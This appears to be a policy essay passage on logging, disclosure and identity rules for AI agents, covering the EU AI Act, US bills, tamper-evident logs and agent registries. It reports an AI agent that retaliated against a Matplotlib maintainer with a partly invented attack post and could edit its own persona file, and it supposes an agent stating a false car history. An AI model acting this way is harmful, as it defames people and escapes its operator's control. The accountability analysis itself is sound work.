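In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In their July motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it had to replace over a million chats chosen for the sample because those chats no longer existed. They also argue that its privacy objections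 were hollow, because by June 2023 it had already assembled 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, for its own tests. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample and accuses the newspaper of invading users' privacy. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The main copyright question is before Stein, who accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

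A retention law could restrict the use of agents' logs to disputes about what the agents did. This limit would help against the company that holds the logs and against courts in the same country, but a foreign court might not respect it. Not keeping the data is the safest protection against unexpected demands for it, but a retention duty forbids that.

### Sealing the contents separately

Engineers can make a log expose less private information and still be able to detect tampering. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the hash chain holds only a short record of each event, with a hash of its contents and some unencrypted details such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the contents, called the payload, and stores them separately. Someone can then check that an event is in the log without reading its contents.

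Each payload has its own key, so that an auditor interested in three events out of a thousand can open just those three. The recorder doesn't need to store a thousand keys, because it calculates them with a key derivation function, HKDF. This function combines a secret with a label to produce a new key. The same inputs always give the same key, but nobody can work back from the key to the secret. The recorder applies it twice:

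Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, name of epoch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, name of event i)

Kₜ is the key for an epoch of 100 events, and kₜ,ᵢ is the key for a single event in it. Suppose selling the car took 400 events, or four epochs. Ben's lawyer might receive the event keys for Ana's instruction, her approval and the false message. The lawyer decrypts those three payloads, checks that their hashes match the ones in the chain, and learns nothing about the contents of the other 397.

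Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the auditor accepts individual keys. If a court orders the operator to hand over an epoch key, the recipient can calculate the keys to all 100 events in that epoch. The master secret would open all 400 events. A judge could order the release of only three event keys, but the design can't enforce that limit. The researchers suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a record meets some condition without revealing it, might one day do better.

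The publishers' refusal of OpenAI's targeted search shows why a court might order more than three keys. If Ana's side chooses which events to open, Ben has to trust the choice. He could use the unencrypted details to choose for himself, for example by requesting every message the agent sent on the day he asked about accidents. But those details are themselves revealing. The court in *Digital Rights Ireland* was troubled by records of the times and types of activity, without any content.

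Encryption also lets the operator erase entries without breaking the chain. If the operator destroys the key to a payload, nobody can read the payload, but its hash stays in place and the other entries still pass every check. In this design, deleting a single event's key would achieve nothing, because anyone with the epoch key could recalculate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy the epoch key or re-encrypt the remaining material. But the master secret can regenerate the epoch key, and destroying the master secret would make the whole log unreadable, including the evidence that Ben needs.

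It would be simpler to give each event an independent random key. At 32 bytes each, 400 keys would take up less than 13 kilobytes. The operator could destroy one key without affecting the rest, but would also have to destroy any backups of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

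Key destruction could also be used to destroy evidence under the pretext of protecting privacy. If Ana held the keys, she could destroy the one protecting "don't mention that", leaving only its hash, and say she was deleting personal data. C-Trace records deletion requests as separate events, and a log that did the same could at least show whether anyone had asked for the erasure. The risk is another reason for someone other than Ana to hold the keys, under fixed rules for releasing or destroying them.

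### Whether a hash is personal data

If a hash of Ben's message counts as personal data, a permanent chain of hashes has the same legal problem as a permanent chain of messages. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said that a hash of personal data generally remains personal data. It advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if that conflicts with data protection principles.

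The board's concern has a practical basis. Nobody can reverse a hash, but anyone can guess the original text, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. One graphics card can try every ten-digit phone number in seconds. Adding a long random number to each text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. If the operator later destroys both the number and the text, the remaining hash is practically useless.

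The Court of Justice has been more flexible than the board's draft. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), it held that data stripped of names can be personal data for a company that can identify the people, but not for a recipient with no realistic means of doing so. On that reasoning, the hash of Ben's message would be personal data for the operator while it held the original, but perhaps not for a stranger who saw only the hash.

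Publishing an epoch root is safer than publishing a hash of one message, because a stranger who wanted to test a guess about Ben's message against the root would also need the exact records of the other events in the epoch, or their hashes. The main legal risk therefore comes from the operator's private store of messages and keys rather than from the published root.

### When the missing field is the evidence

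A company can remove too much from its logs, as the sample of 20 million chats shows. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the data "unusable". In January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. According to the News Plaintiffs, even that version hid some of their own names and web domains, the obvious terms to search for.

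Every part of Ana's log presents a similar choice, and a missing field can make a complaint undecidable.

| What the operator might remove | The privacy reason | Who might need it later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's exact instructions | They may mention her debts, health or family | Ben, to prove that she hid the accident |
| Notes from earlier sessions | Most have nothing to do with the car | Ben, if she gave the instruction weeks before |
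| Pages the agent read | They may contain strangers' details | Ana, to show that a website supplied the false claim |
| Ben's messages | He did not know that anyone was recording them | Ana, to show that he already knew about the accident |

Deleting the provider's copy also has a drawback, because that copy could show whether Ana had reworded her instruction. OpenAI normally removes API content from its logs after 30 days, and it stores nothing for customers with a zero-retention agreement. If Ben discovered the accident six weeks after the sale, the best independent check on Ana's log could already be gone. OpenAI also plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company can't read them. This would protect users from demands like the publishers', but it could make OpenAI's stored copies useless for checking anyone's log.

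A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text encrypted for a short period, and to keep it longer only if someone complains about the conversation. This resembles the freezing orders that the Court of Justice has accepted. Most people would not have a
long-lived record, but the policy would fail buyers who discover a defect after the text has been deleted. The case for replacing disclosure with logs depends on those buyers having a remedy.

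An operator also cannot safely decide which remarks are irrelevant. If Ben sued for misrepresentation, he would usually have to show that he relied on the false sentence. His comment that he starts a new job on Monday could support his case, though it looks like the first line to delete, because his need for a car by then helps to explain why he believed the sentence and bought without an inspection.

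## Who is bound, and who will ask for the log

Even a perfect log doesn't help Ben if no law required anyone to keep it, or if he never asks for it. Premise 7 is that a retention duty would cover the agents that matter, and that someone would request the log when it was needed. The European Union's AI Act is a good place to start because it contains both a duty to disclose and a duty to log.

### Disclosure now, logs later

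Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the same minimum applies to operators (European Commission, *Article 26*).

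| | Disclosure, Article 50(1) | Logging, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those meant to interact directly with people | High-risk systems only |
| Who has the duty | The provider | The provider and the operator, each for the logs it controls |
| What they must do | Make sure people know, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
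| When it applies | Since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |

Lawmakers originally set the main logging duties to start on the same day as the disclosure duty. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the logging duties but left the disclosure date unchanged. Cooley attributes the delay to the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance, which were not ready.

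For an agent that sells cars, books tables or answers email, EU law therefore now requires disclosure but not a log, the reverse of replacing disclosure with logs. The logging requirement has been delayed, partly because standards were slow to arrive. Even after the delay, it will deliberately cover only high-risk uses, and the Act's list of those does not include selling a used car.

Where the Act does require logs, it often requires disclosure too. Under Article 26(11), operators of most kinds of high-risk system must tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. From December 2027, an employer whose agent screens job applicants will have to keep the log and inform the applicants.

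The logging duty also requires less than Ben would need. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum fields, such as the times of each use and the data that produced a match, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. It does not require a record of what a user told an agent. The amending law, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

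Ben could not demand such a log under the Act anyway. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider to open its logs to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the EU's own regulator, further powers over agents whose maker also built the underlying model. The office can inspect the maker's premises and order the maker to retain any data needed to check compliance. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not simply pass Ana's instructions to Ben for his lawsuit.

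Ben himself can use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about him. The copy would include his own messages but probably not Ana's instruction, and he would need to know which company to ask.

### What Article 50 requires of an agent

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. If its provider can't predict when it will meet a human, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet one.

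The second half of that advice, disclosing who sent the agent, goes beyond the law. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. Identity disclosure rests for now on the Commission's reading in its guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A provider that built in AI disclosure but left out the user's name would therefore have a respectable defence.

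Under the guidelines, an email from an agent could carry an AI label at the top. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word like "assistant", which Ben could easily take to mean a person. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it.

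Article 50 doesn't require disclosure where it is already obvious that the other side is an AI. Because nearly everyone now knows that agents exist, this exception could have left the rule with little effect. The Commission limits it to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and rejects the argument that general awareness of AI is enough. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but an agent that answers strangers' questions about a used car does not, particularly because its audience may include elderly people and others with little experience of AI.

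Two other limits narrow the duty to disclose. It would not apply if Ana properly reviewed each draft and sent it herself, because she would then be the one talking to Ben. Merely being able to step in would not be enough. The duty also excludes exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. So Amazon could not rely on Article 50 to learn that an agent was browsing its shop, but an employee who answered the agent's complaint about a late parcel would be entitled to know.

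The Act imposes no operator's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though someone who regularly makes money from an activity is acting professionally. Ana is selling her own car once, so she is probably exempt. The provider of her agent is not exempt, even if it gives the software away under an open-source licence. But the provider of a component, such as a model or a tool that others build into an agent, has no duty under Article 50. If Ana assembled an agent from free components on her laptop, it would be hard to say who had to make it disclose that it is an AI.

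A disclosure duty on providers is easier to check than a duty to keep logs. A regulator can buy an agent, have it write to a volunteer, and see whether it identifies itself. To check whether operators kept complete records of past conversations, the regulator needs access to those records and some independent evidence of what they should contain.

### American law on agents and logs

No general federal law in the United States requires anyone to log what AI agents do. The most relevant state law, California's Assembly Bill 316, concerns liability for what they do. Since 1 January 2026, it has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Ana could not escape liability by saying that the agent came up with the sentence on its own. She could still argue that the sentence did not cause Ben's loss, or that someone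 else shared the blame.

The law does not require Ana to keep anything, but it makes a log less important to Ben. A fraud claim depends on what Ana knew, and her instructions would help prove that. But US sales law also treats a seller's factual statement about the goods as a warranty, which she breaks if the statement is false, even if she believed it. If a court treats the agent's words as Ana's, Ben can claim his $3,000 using only the message on his phone. Her instructions would then matter mainly for punitive damages and for any claim she brings against the agent's maker.

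California also has a disclosure law, in force since 2019. It bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity when the aim is to knowingly deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law could apply to Ana if she had told the agent to hide the accident and pose as a person, but probably not if the agent had invented the clean history without her knowledge.

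The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 9 September 2026, addresses a different problem. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), many organisations do not know how many agents are running on their own networks. The bill would have the standards agency NIST write rules for listing those agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to follow these rules when they buy or deploy agents, and everyone else could treat them as guidance.

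An inventory and live monitoring would probably produce records, but the announcement mentions no duty to retain them or show them to outsiders. The bill is meant to protect the organisation whose network an agent runs on, and Ben is not in that position. Ana would not be bound, and a consumer company selling her an agent would be bound only if it had a federal contract. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December.

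### Why nobody may ask

The second half of premise 7 raises the problem that a counterparty who never learns that an agent was involved has no reason to request a log. Such requests become less likely as agents get better at passing for people.

The problem is smaller when the victim would discover the harm anyway. Once the garage tells Ben about the accident, he has a reason to pursue Ana, whether or not he suspects that she used an agent. If he sues in an ordinary court, his lawyer will probably request every document about the sale, and an honest answer would include the agent's log. Small-claims courts often don't allow such requests, but a judge could still ask Ana how she came to write the sentence.

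Other harms give no sign that anything happened. A buyer who paid $500 too much because an agent had worked out how desperate he was will think he just bargained badly. Someone who spent a month confiding in an invented friend may never find out that the friend wasn't real. People like these have no reason to ask for the log, so nobody would open it even if it were complete and well preserved.

The trigger problem also weakens penalties. The standard economic model of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, multiplies the size of a penalty by the chance of receiving it:

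expected penalty = chance of being caught × fine

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The same limits will apply to missing logs once the logging duties begin. Suppose a company with a turnover of €400 million, and so a maximum fine of €15 million, keeps no logs and one of its agents' dealings goes wrong. The probabilities below are invented.

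- The counterparty suspects that an agent was involved: 5%.
- A counterparty who suspects this complains and asks for the log: 20%.
- The authority takes up the complaint and imposes the maximum fine: 10%.

The chance of a fine is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, so the expected penalty is €15,000. If proper logs cost €100,000 a year, a company that cared only about money would not keep them.

Now suppose the agent had said at the start that it was an AI. The first chance rises from 5% to 100%, the chance of a fine rises to 2%, and the expected penalty becomes €300,000. Without disclosure, the maximum fine would have to be €300 million to produce the same expected penalty. Disclosure therefore makes the logging duty easier to enforce, which weakens the case for replacing disclosure with logs.

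The calculation understates the chance that a large operator will be fined. If a company's agents had 1,000 bad dealings, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a fine, the chance of at least one fine would be about 63%. The real figure is probably lower, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. Writing that fools one buyer will probably fool most of the others.

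Regulators could also inspect logs without waiting for a complaint. If they checked 2% of companies each year and fined every one without logs, the expected penalty would again be €300,000. Financial regulators already inspect brokers' archives this way, although that did not stop staff at big banks from using private phones for years. Inspection makes sense for companies whose agents deal with thousands of people, but no authority is going to inspect Ana's laptop.

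A disclosure duty has a weaker form of the same problem. If an agent deceives someone about being an AI, that person may never discover the breach, and so may never have the grounds for suspicion that the AI Act requires for a complaint. But the problem disappears when firms obey the disclosure rule, because Ben then knows he is dealing with an AI.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent that was openly an AI published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had no way to find out who ran it. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free and very widely used library for drawing charts. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent, calling itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the code. He rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. Willison (2026) notes that the project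 had labelled the task a "good first issue", and Shambaugh had meant it to help new programmers learn.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Some of its details were invented. The agent later apologised, but continued to submit code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

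AI disclosure helped Shambaugh. He writes that he already knew the author was an agent, so he did not think the post came from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. He could also answer it publicly within a day, explaining what such agents do. But he could not hold anyone responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, and he concluded that it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer it was on.

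The best evidence came from a third party's records. GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code, publishes what each account does. Using a method a reader sent him, Shambaugh reconstructed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. The regular pace, day and night, suggested that software was acting without a person at the keyboard, but the records did not show what instructions the software had received.

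The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about a week after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates this contact to mid-February. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering or reading the post. According to Shambaugh's published account, most of the operator's messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also supplied the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the lines "Don’t stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when those two lines had appeared.

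Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an agent. He had no activity logs beyond GitHub's. A full log of the operator's messages, with dated versions of the personality file, could have largely settled which explanation was true.

That log would have been hard to obtain under a retention duty. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Each provider could have stored its own part, but an investigator would first have needed to know which providers to ask. The law could have required the makers of OpenClaw to build in logging, but the software is open source, so anyone can remove the logging on their own machine. The AI Act's duties for operators probably wouldn't cover a private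 person running an experiment, even if a coding agent counted as high-risk, which it normally does not.

In the United States, someone defamed by an unknown person can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order the website to identify the account holder. Courts usually first require the claimant to show that the claim has substance, because anonymous speech has legal protection. The process costs money and may lead only to a disposable email address. If it succeeds, the claimant can demand the operator's log, assuming the operator kept one.

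Ben knew whose car he was buying but not that software wrote the messages. Shambaugh knew about the software but not who operated it, so identity disclosure would have helped him far more than a sealed log, which he could not have asked for without knowing who held it. The idea that logs might at least replace identity disclosure therefore works only if some third party, such as the website, can reliably connect the agent to a person.

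### When the log is missing

Suppose Ben does find Ana and asks for the log, but she has none. Whether anyone has a reason to keep a log depends on what happens next.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic information. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure that harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. Harsher measures require a finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

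Courts do impose the heavier sanctions. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a dispute over Google's app store, Google employees had kept discussing relevant business in chats set to delete after a day. Judge James Donato told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

Ana would often escape the rule, though. If her agent deleted its logs every 30 days and Ben complained on day 40, the logs were gone before she had a duty to preserve them. If the agent never kept a log, she had nothing to preserve. If she carelessly lost the logs after his complaint, she would face only the milder measures. State courts, where Ben would sue, have their own rules, and some are stricter. New York's courts can let a jury draw the unfavourable inference when logs are lost through negligence.

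A retention law would not automatically close these gaps. The committee that drafted the present Rule 37(e) noted that a party may have a separate legal duty to keep records without owing that duty to its opponent in a particular lawsuit. If the party broke the retention law, that would not by itself prove that its efforts to preserve evidence were unreasonable. If a legislature wants a missing log to count against the operator, it should say so in the law that requires the log.

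The EU has come closer to this in its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that makers put on the market after that date. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

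The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product without a legally required logging function. But the AI Act will not require logs even from high-risk systems until December 2027, so no such rule applies to most agents.

The directive also covers too few kinds of harm to help Ben. It covers injury, property damage, and the loss of non-work data. If Ana's agent had deleted Ben's family photographs from a shared folder, he might have a claim against its maker. But paying too much for a car is a purely financial loss, which the directive excludes. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and it gives no claim against a private user like Ana.

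The European Commission's companion proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered users as well. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If either refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments failed to agree on it.

### Could a presumption make logging enforce itself?

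A general presumption of this kind would be attractive because it would lead operators to keep logs for their own protection. Any operator that could not produce a log would have to disprove the claimant's version of events. Regulators would then have less to inspect.

An honest company would probably save money by keeping logs. Suppose its agents handle 10,000 sales a year, and ten of those lead to claims where the log would have cleared the company. If each claim costs $3,000 when the log is missing, keeping no logs costs $30,000 a year. By Bindschaedler and colleagues' projections, storing outside fingerprints for that many sales costs about $100. Storing and managing the logs themselves would add to this, but the total would probably stay below $30,000.

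A dishonest operator may gain by destroying the log. If Ana's log shows that she ordered the lie, it could expose her to punitive damages of, say, $10,000 on top of the $3,000 she owes Ben. If she destroys the log and the court presumes only that the statement was false and hers, she owes just the $3,000. To remove that incentive, the court would have to presume the worst that the log could plausibly have shown, in this case that she told the agent to hide the accident.

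This harsh presumption would punish people whose laptops broke. A fair version could let operators rebut it with a copy held by someone else, or with evidence of an ordinary fault that affected all their records. It could also apply in full only to companies, which can afford backups. Private users would then have a lighter duty, so Ben would have less protection when dealing with Ana than with a car dealer.

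The presumption would need to cover missing entries as well as missing logs. Otherwise Ana could hand over a file with all forty messages but no instruction about the accident. A court could presume against her if the log contained no instructions, since an agent does not start selling a car unprompted. If the log contained harmless instructions and lacked only the damaging one, Ben would still need the model provider's copy or a fingerprint of the log lodged before the dispute.

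With those fixes, a presumption could replace much of an inspector's work in disputes between a known operator and a claimant who has noticed a loss. It would not help a buyer who never realises that software estimated how much he could be made to pay, because he will not bring the claim in which a court could apply it.

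## Arrangements between disclosure and a sealed log

Buyers like Ben would have a reason to ask for a log if they knew an agent had taken part. They could learn this without learning everything about the agent or its user. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several arrangements in which the counterparty learns something and the rest stays in a record that someone can open later.

| Arrangement | What the counterparty learns, and when | Who has the rest | Which premises it helps |
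|---|---|---|---|
| Coded identifier | At first contact: that it is dealing with an AI, and a reference number | A registrar has the user's name, and the operator has the log | 1 (a later remedy is enough), 2 (contents, for attribution) and 7 (someone asks) |
| Signed authorisation | On arrival or at payment: that the agent is a recognised one, or that its user approved the purchase | The shop, the payment companies and the user each have copies | 2, 3 (changes show) and 4 (courts can rely on it), for the purchase only |
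| Public register | When the agent asks a large platform for access: that its provider has registered and its user has authorised it | The user can get the agent's records | 7, in part |
| Answer on request, notice afterwards | When it asks, or after the deal | The operator has the log | 7, and 1 if the buyer can still withdraw |

### A number plate for agents

Identity binding means checking someone's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a car's number plate, which doesn't identify the owner to passers-by but lets the police look the owner up after a collision. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needs it, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations.

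*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests a format for the plate. The identifier names both the AI system and the instance, which is roughly a single session with a single user. Naming the instance matters because thousands of people may use the same product, and Ben's complaint concerns only one of them. The ID can also carry other facts, such as safety certificates or past incidents, and show different facts to different people.

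A method for tying the agent to Ana comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They extend OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Their method uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token identifies Ana. The company that checked her identity signs it.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent and can include a unique identifier.
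- The delegation token states what the agent may do and until when. Ana signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It can also give the address of an audit log.

A website that receives all three can check which person the agent represents, which amounts to identity disclosure. To turn the tokens into a number plate, a registrar would keep Ana's ID token and Ben would get only a reference. The sale of the car might then go like this:

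1. Ana proves her identity to a registrar, perhaps her bank, and registers the agent's public key.
2. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent sell the car for at least $11,000 until 30 June. The registrar issues the reference K7-4921.
3. The agent's first message to Ben begins, "I am an AI agent, reference K7-4921." The agent signs this message and every later one with its private key.
4. The recorder logs each message with its signature, the reference and a hash of the delegation token. The operator lodges the log's root with a timestamping service.
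5. After the garage finds the damage, Ben takes the reference and the signed message to court. The court orders the registrar to name Ana and say who holds the log.
6. Ben's lawyer finds the log entry with the same signature, and reads back from there to Ana's instructions.

Ben now knows from the start that he is dealing with software. He can offer less, pay for an inspection and keep his new job to himself, so a later remedy has much less harm to make up for. He also knows that a log exists and how to reach it. Ana's name stays private unless he has a complaint, and the registrar never needs to see the messages.

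The last step still depends on what the log contains. The delegation token records Ana's formal permission, including the minimum price and the deadline. But she would have typed "don't mention that" in her chat with the agent, which no token records.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues consider a harder case in which a user has an agent create several other agents, possibly at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. Each new agent gives the telephone company an ID that links back to the original agent, and the company stores the ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the AI companies, obtain a warrant for their logs if necessary, and trace the calls to the user. The researchers concede that the police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

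### China's divided register

China has built a national system of this kind, described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). It splits the link between an agent and its user across two government agencies. The State Information Center knows which pseudonym belongs to the agent, and the Ministry of Public Security knows whose pseudonym it is. An investigator has to go to both to identify the user. Businesses that deal with the agent learn nothing that identifies the user.

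Several of the paper's authors work for bodies that run the system, but they acknowledge its main weakness. The separation is organisational, not mathematical, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that compelling both at least leaves evidence in each. That may deter a dishonest official, but it is little protection against the government that controls both. The public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper gives no results from use.

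He and colleagues also make a general argument that resembles the substitution claim. They say that when an agent causes legal harm, only a reliable way to trace the action to a particular person has legal force, because someone could watch an anonymous wrongdoer in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. They are right about compensation, but their argument does not cover what Ben could have done before he paid. They also accept that the registered person may not be the responsible one, since Ana could pay a cousin to register the agent in his name.

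### Signed purchases and signed visits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to prove that a user authorised a purchase. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a related system, the protocol represents this authorisation as signed mandates tied by hash to the transaction's contents, and returns receipts.

Suppose Ana's agent is buying headphones. She signs a mandate that lets it spend up to $200. The shop signs the basket, which lists the model and a price of $180. Ana signs the basket too if she is present; otherwise, her earlier mandate covers it. Another mandate can show the payment network that an agent took part. The shop, the payment companies and Ana can all keep copies, so if she later claims that her limit was $100, the shop can produce her signed mandate. This is better evidence than a log that only she holds, because people with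 opposing interests have the same signed text.

The mandates cover the purchase but not the conversation before it. For Ben's car, they would show the price and the vehicle but not who made up the clean history. A version for used goods could require the seller to sign a short description, including any accidents, before the buyer pays. If Ana, not her agent, had to sign it, Ben would have her own statement and would not need her log to prove she made it.

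A signed authorisation can also be copied. If an agent presented the same $200 authorisation to two shops at the same moment, it might spend $400. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that makes each authorisation usable only once. The paper's own design reserves the amount against the user's limits before a purchase can go ahead.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies earlier, when the agent arrives at a shop's website. The agent signs its request, and the shop checks the signature against a key listed for an approved agent. Web Bot Auth, which a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has been drafting, does something similar without a payment company. The agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address and signs each request with the matching private key. A website can tell that a visit came from, say, OpenAI's agent, but not who the user is.

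A Web Bot Auth signature gives shops the notice that Amazon wanted from Perplexity, but it doesn't notify Ben, who receives messages rather than web requests. The signature also typically covers the site's address and the time, but not what the agent typed there, so a stored copy can prove that the agent visited a site but not that it made a false statement.

All three protocols are still at an early stage. Only one of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied signed its web requests, and there appears to be no public count of purchases made under Google's or Visa's protocol. OpenAI and Stripe promote a rival to Google's protocol. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, one of the most widely used standards for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*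 judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would give registered agents a right of access to large platforms, so that users have less reason to hide their agents. His office released a draft in June 2026, and he introduced the bill on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

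The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require platforms with more than 50 million US users to let an agent act for a user on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the agent would have to show that its user had authorised it.

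A platform could turn away an agent if its provider had not registered, the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or the user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards, but it would have to report each refusal under them to the FTC and explain it to the provider. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal. Amazon could therefore know it was dealing with an agent but would not be free to exclude every agent that competes with its own.

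The draft also counts people who run agents for themselves as providers, so Ana would have to register even if her agent ran on her laptop. This would narrow one of the gaps in premise 7, but only for agents that use large platforms.

The record-keeping duty would do little for Ben. The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to its user on request, except for any that the user has told it to delete. Ana could therefore read the log and have the damaging parts erased, while Ben would have no right to see it. If she advertised the car on Facebook, which is large enough for the draft to cover, Meta would know that an agent was at work but would not have to tell Ben. The bill would be much more useful to him if it also required a label on messages from registered agents and a minimum retention period that users cannot shorten.

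Davis Wright Tremaine notes other gaps. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate access point, and does not address an agent that works through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. It also leaves open when an agent can bind its user and who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the draft's technical prerequisites are not yet in place. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December.

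### Answers on request and notice after the deal

A lighter rule would let agents begin without saying they are AI, but require them to answer truthfully if asked. After a deal, the other side would get a message explaining that an agent had taken part and how to obtain the log. Utah has had a form of the first duty since 2024, requiring businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers to say so if a consumer clearly asks.

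Suppose Ben asks in his twelfth message whether he is talking to a bot, and the agent replies that it is an AI agent acting for the seller. He can then take the same precautions as under the number plate, but he may already have mentioned that his old car has died. If the agent claims to be a person, Ben has the message on his own phone as evidence.

If he never asks, he pays Ana $12,000 on Saturday and gets a message that evening: "An AI agent wrote the messages about this car. To request its records, quote K7-4921 by 30 September." He then knows about the log while it still exists, which removes much of the trigger problem. He might also have the car inspected on Monday instead of learning about the accident months later, but he has already agreed the price and paid.

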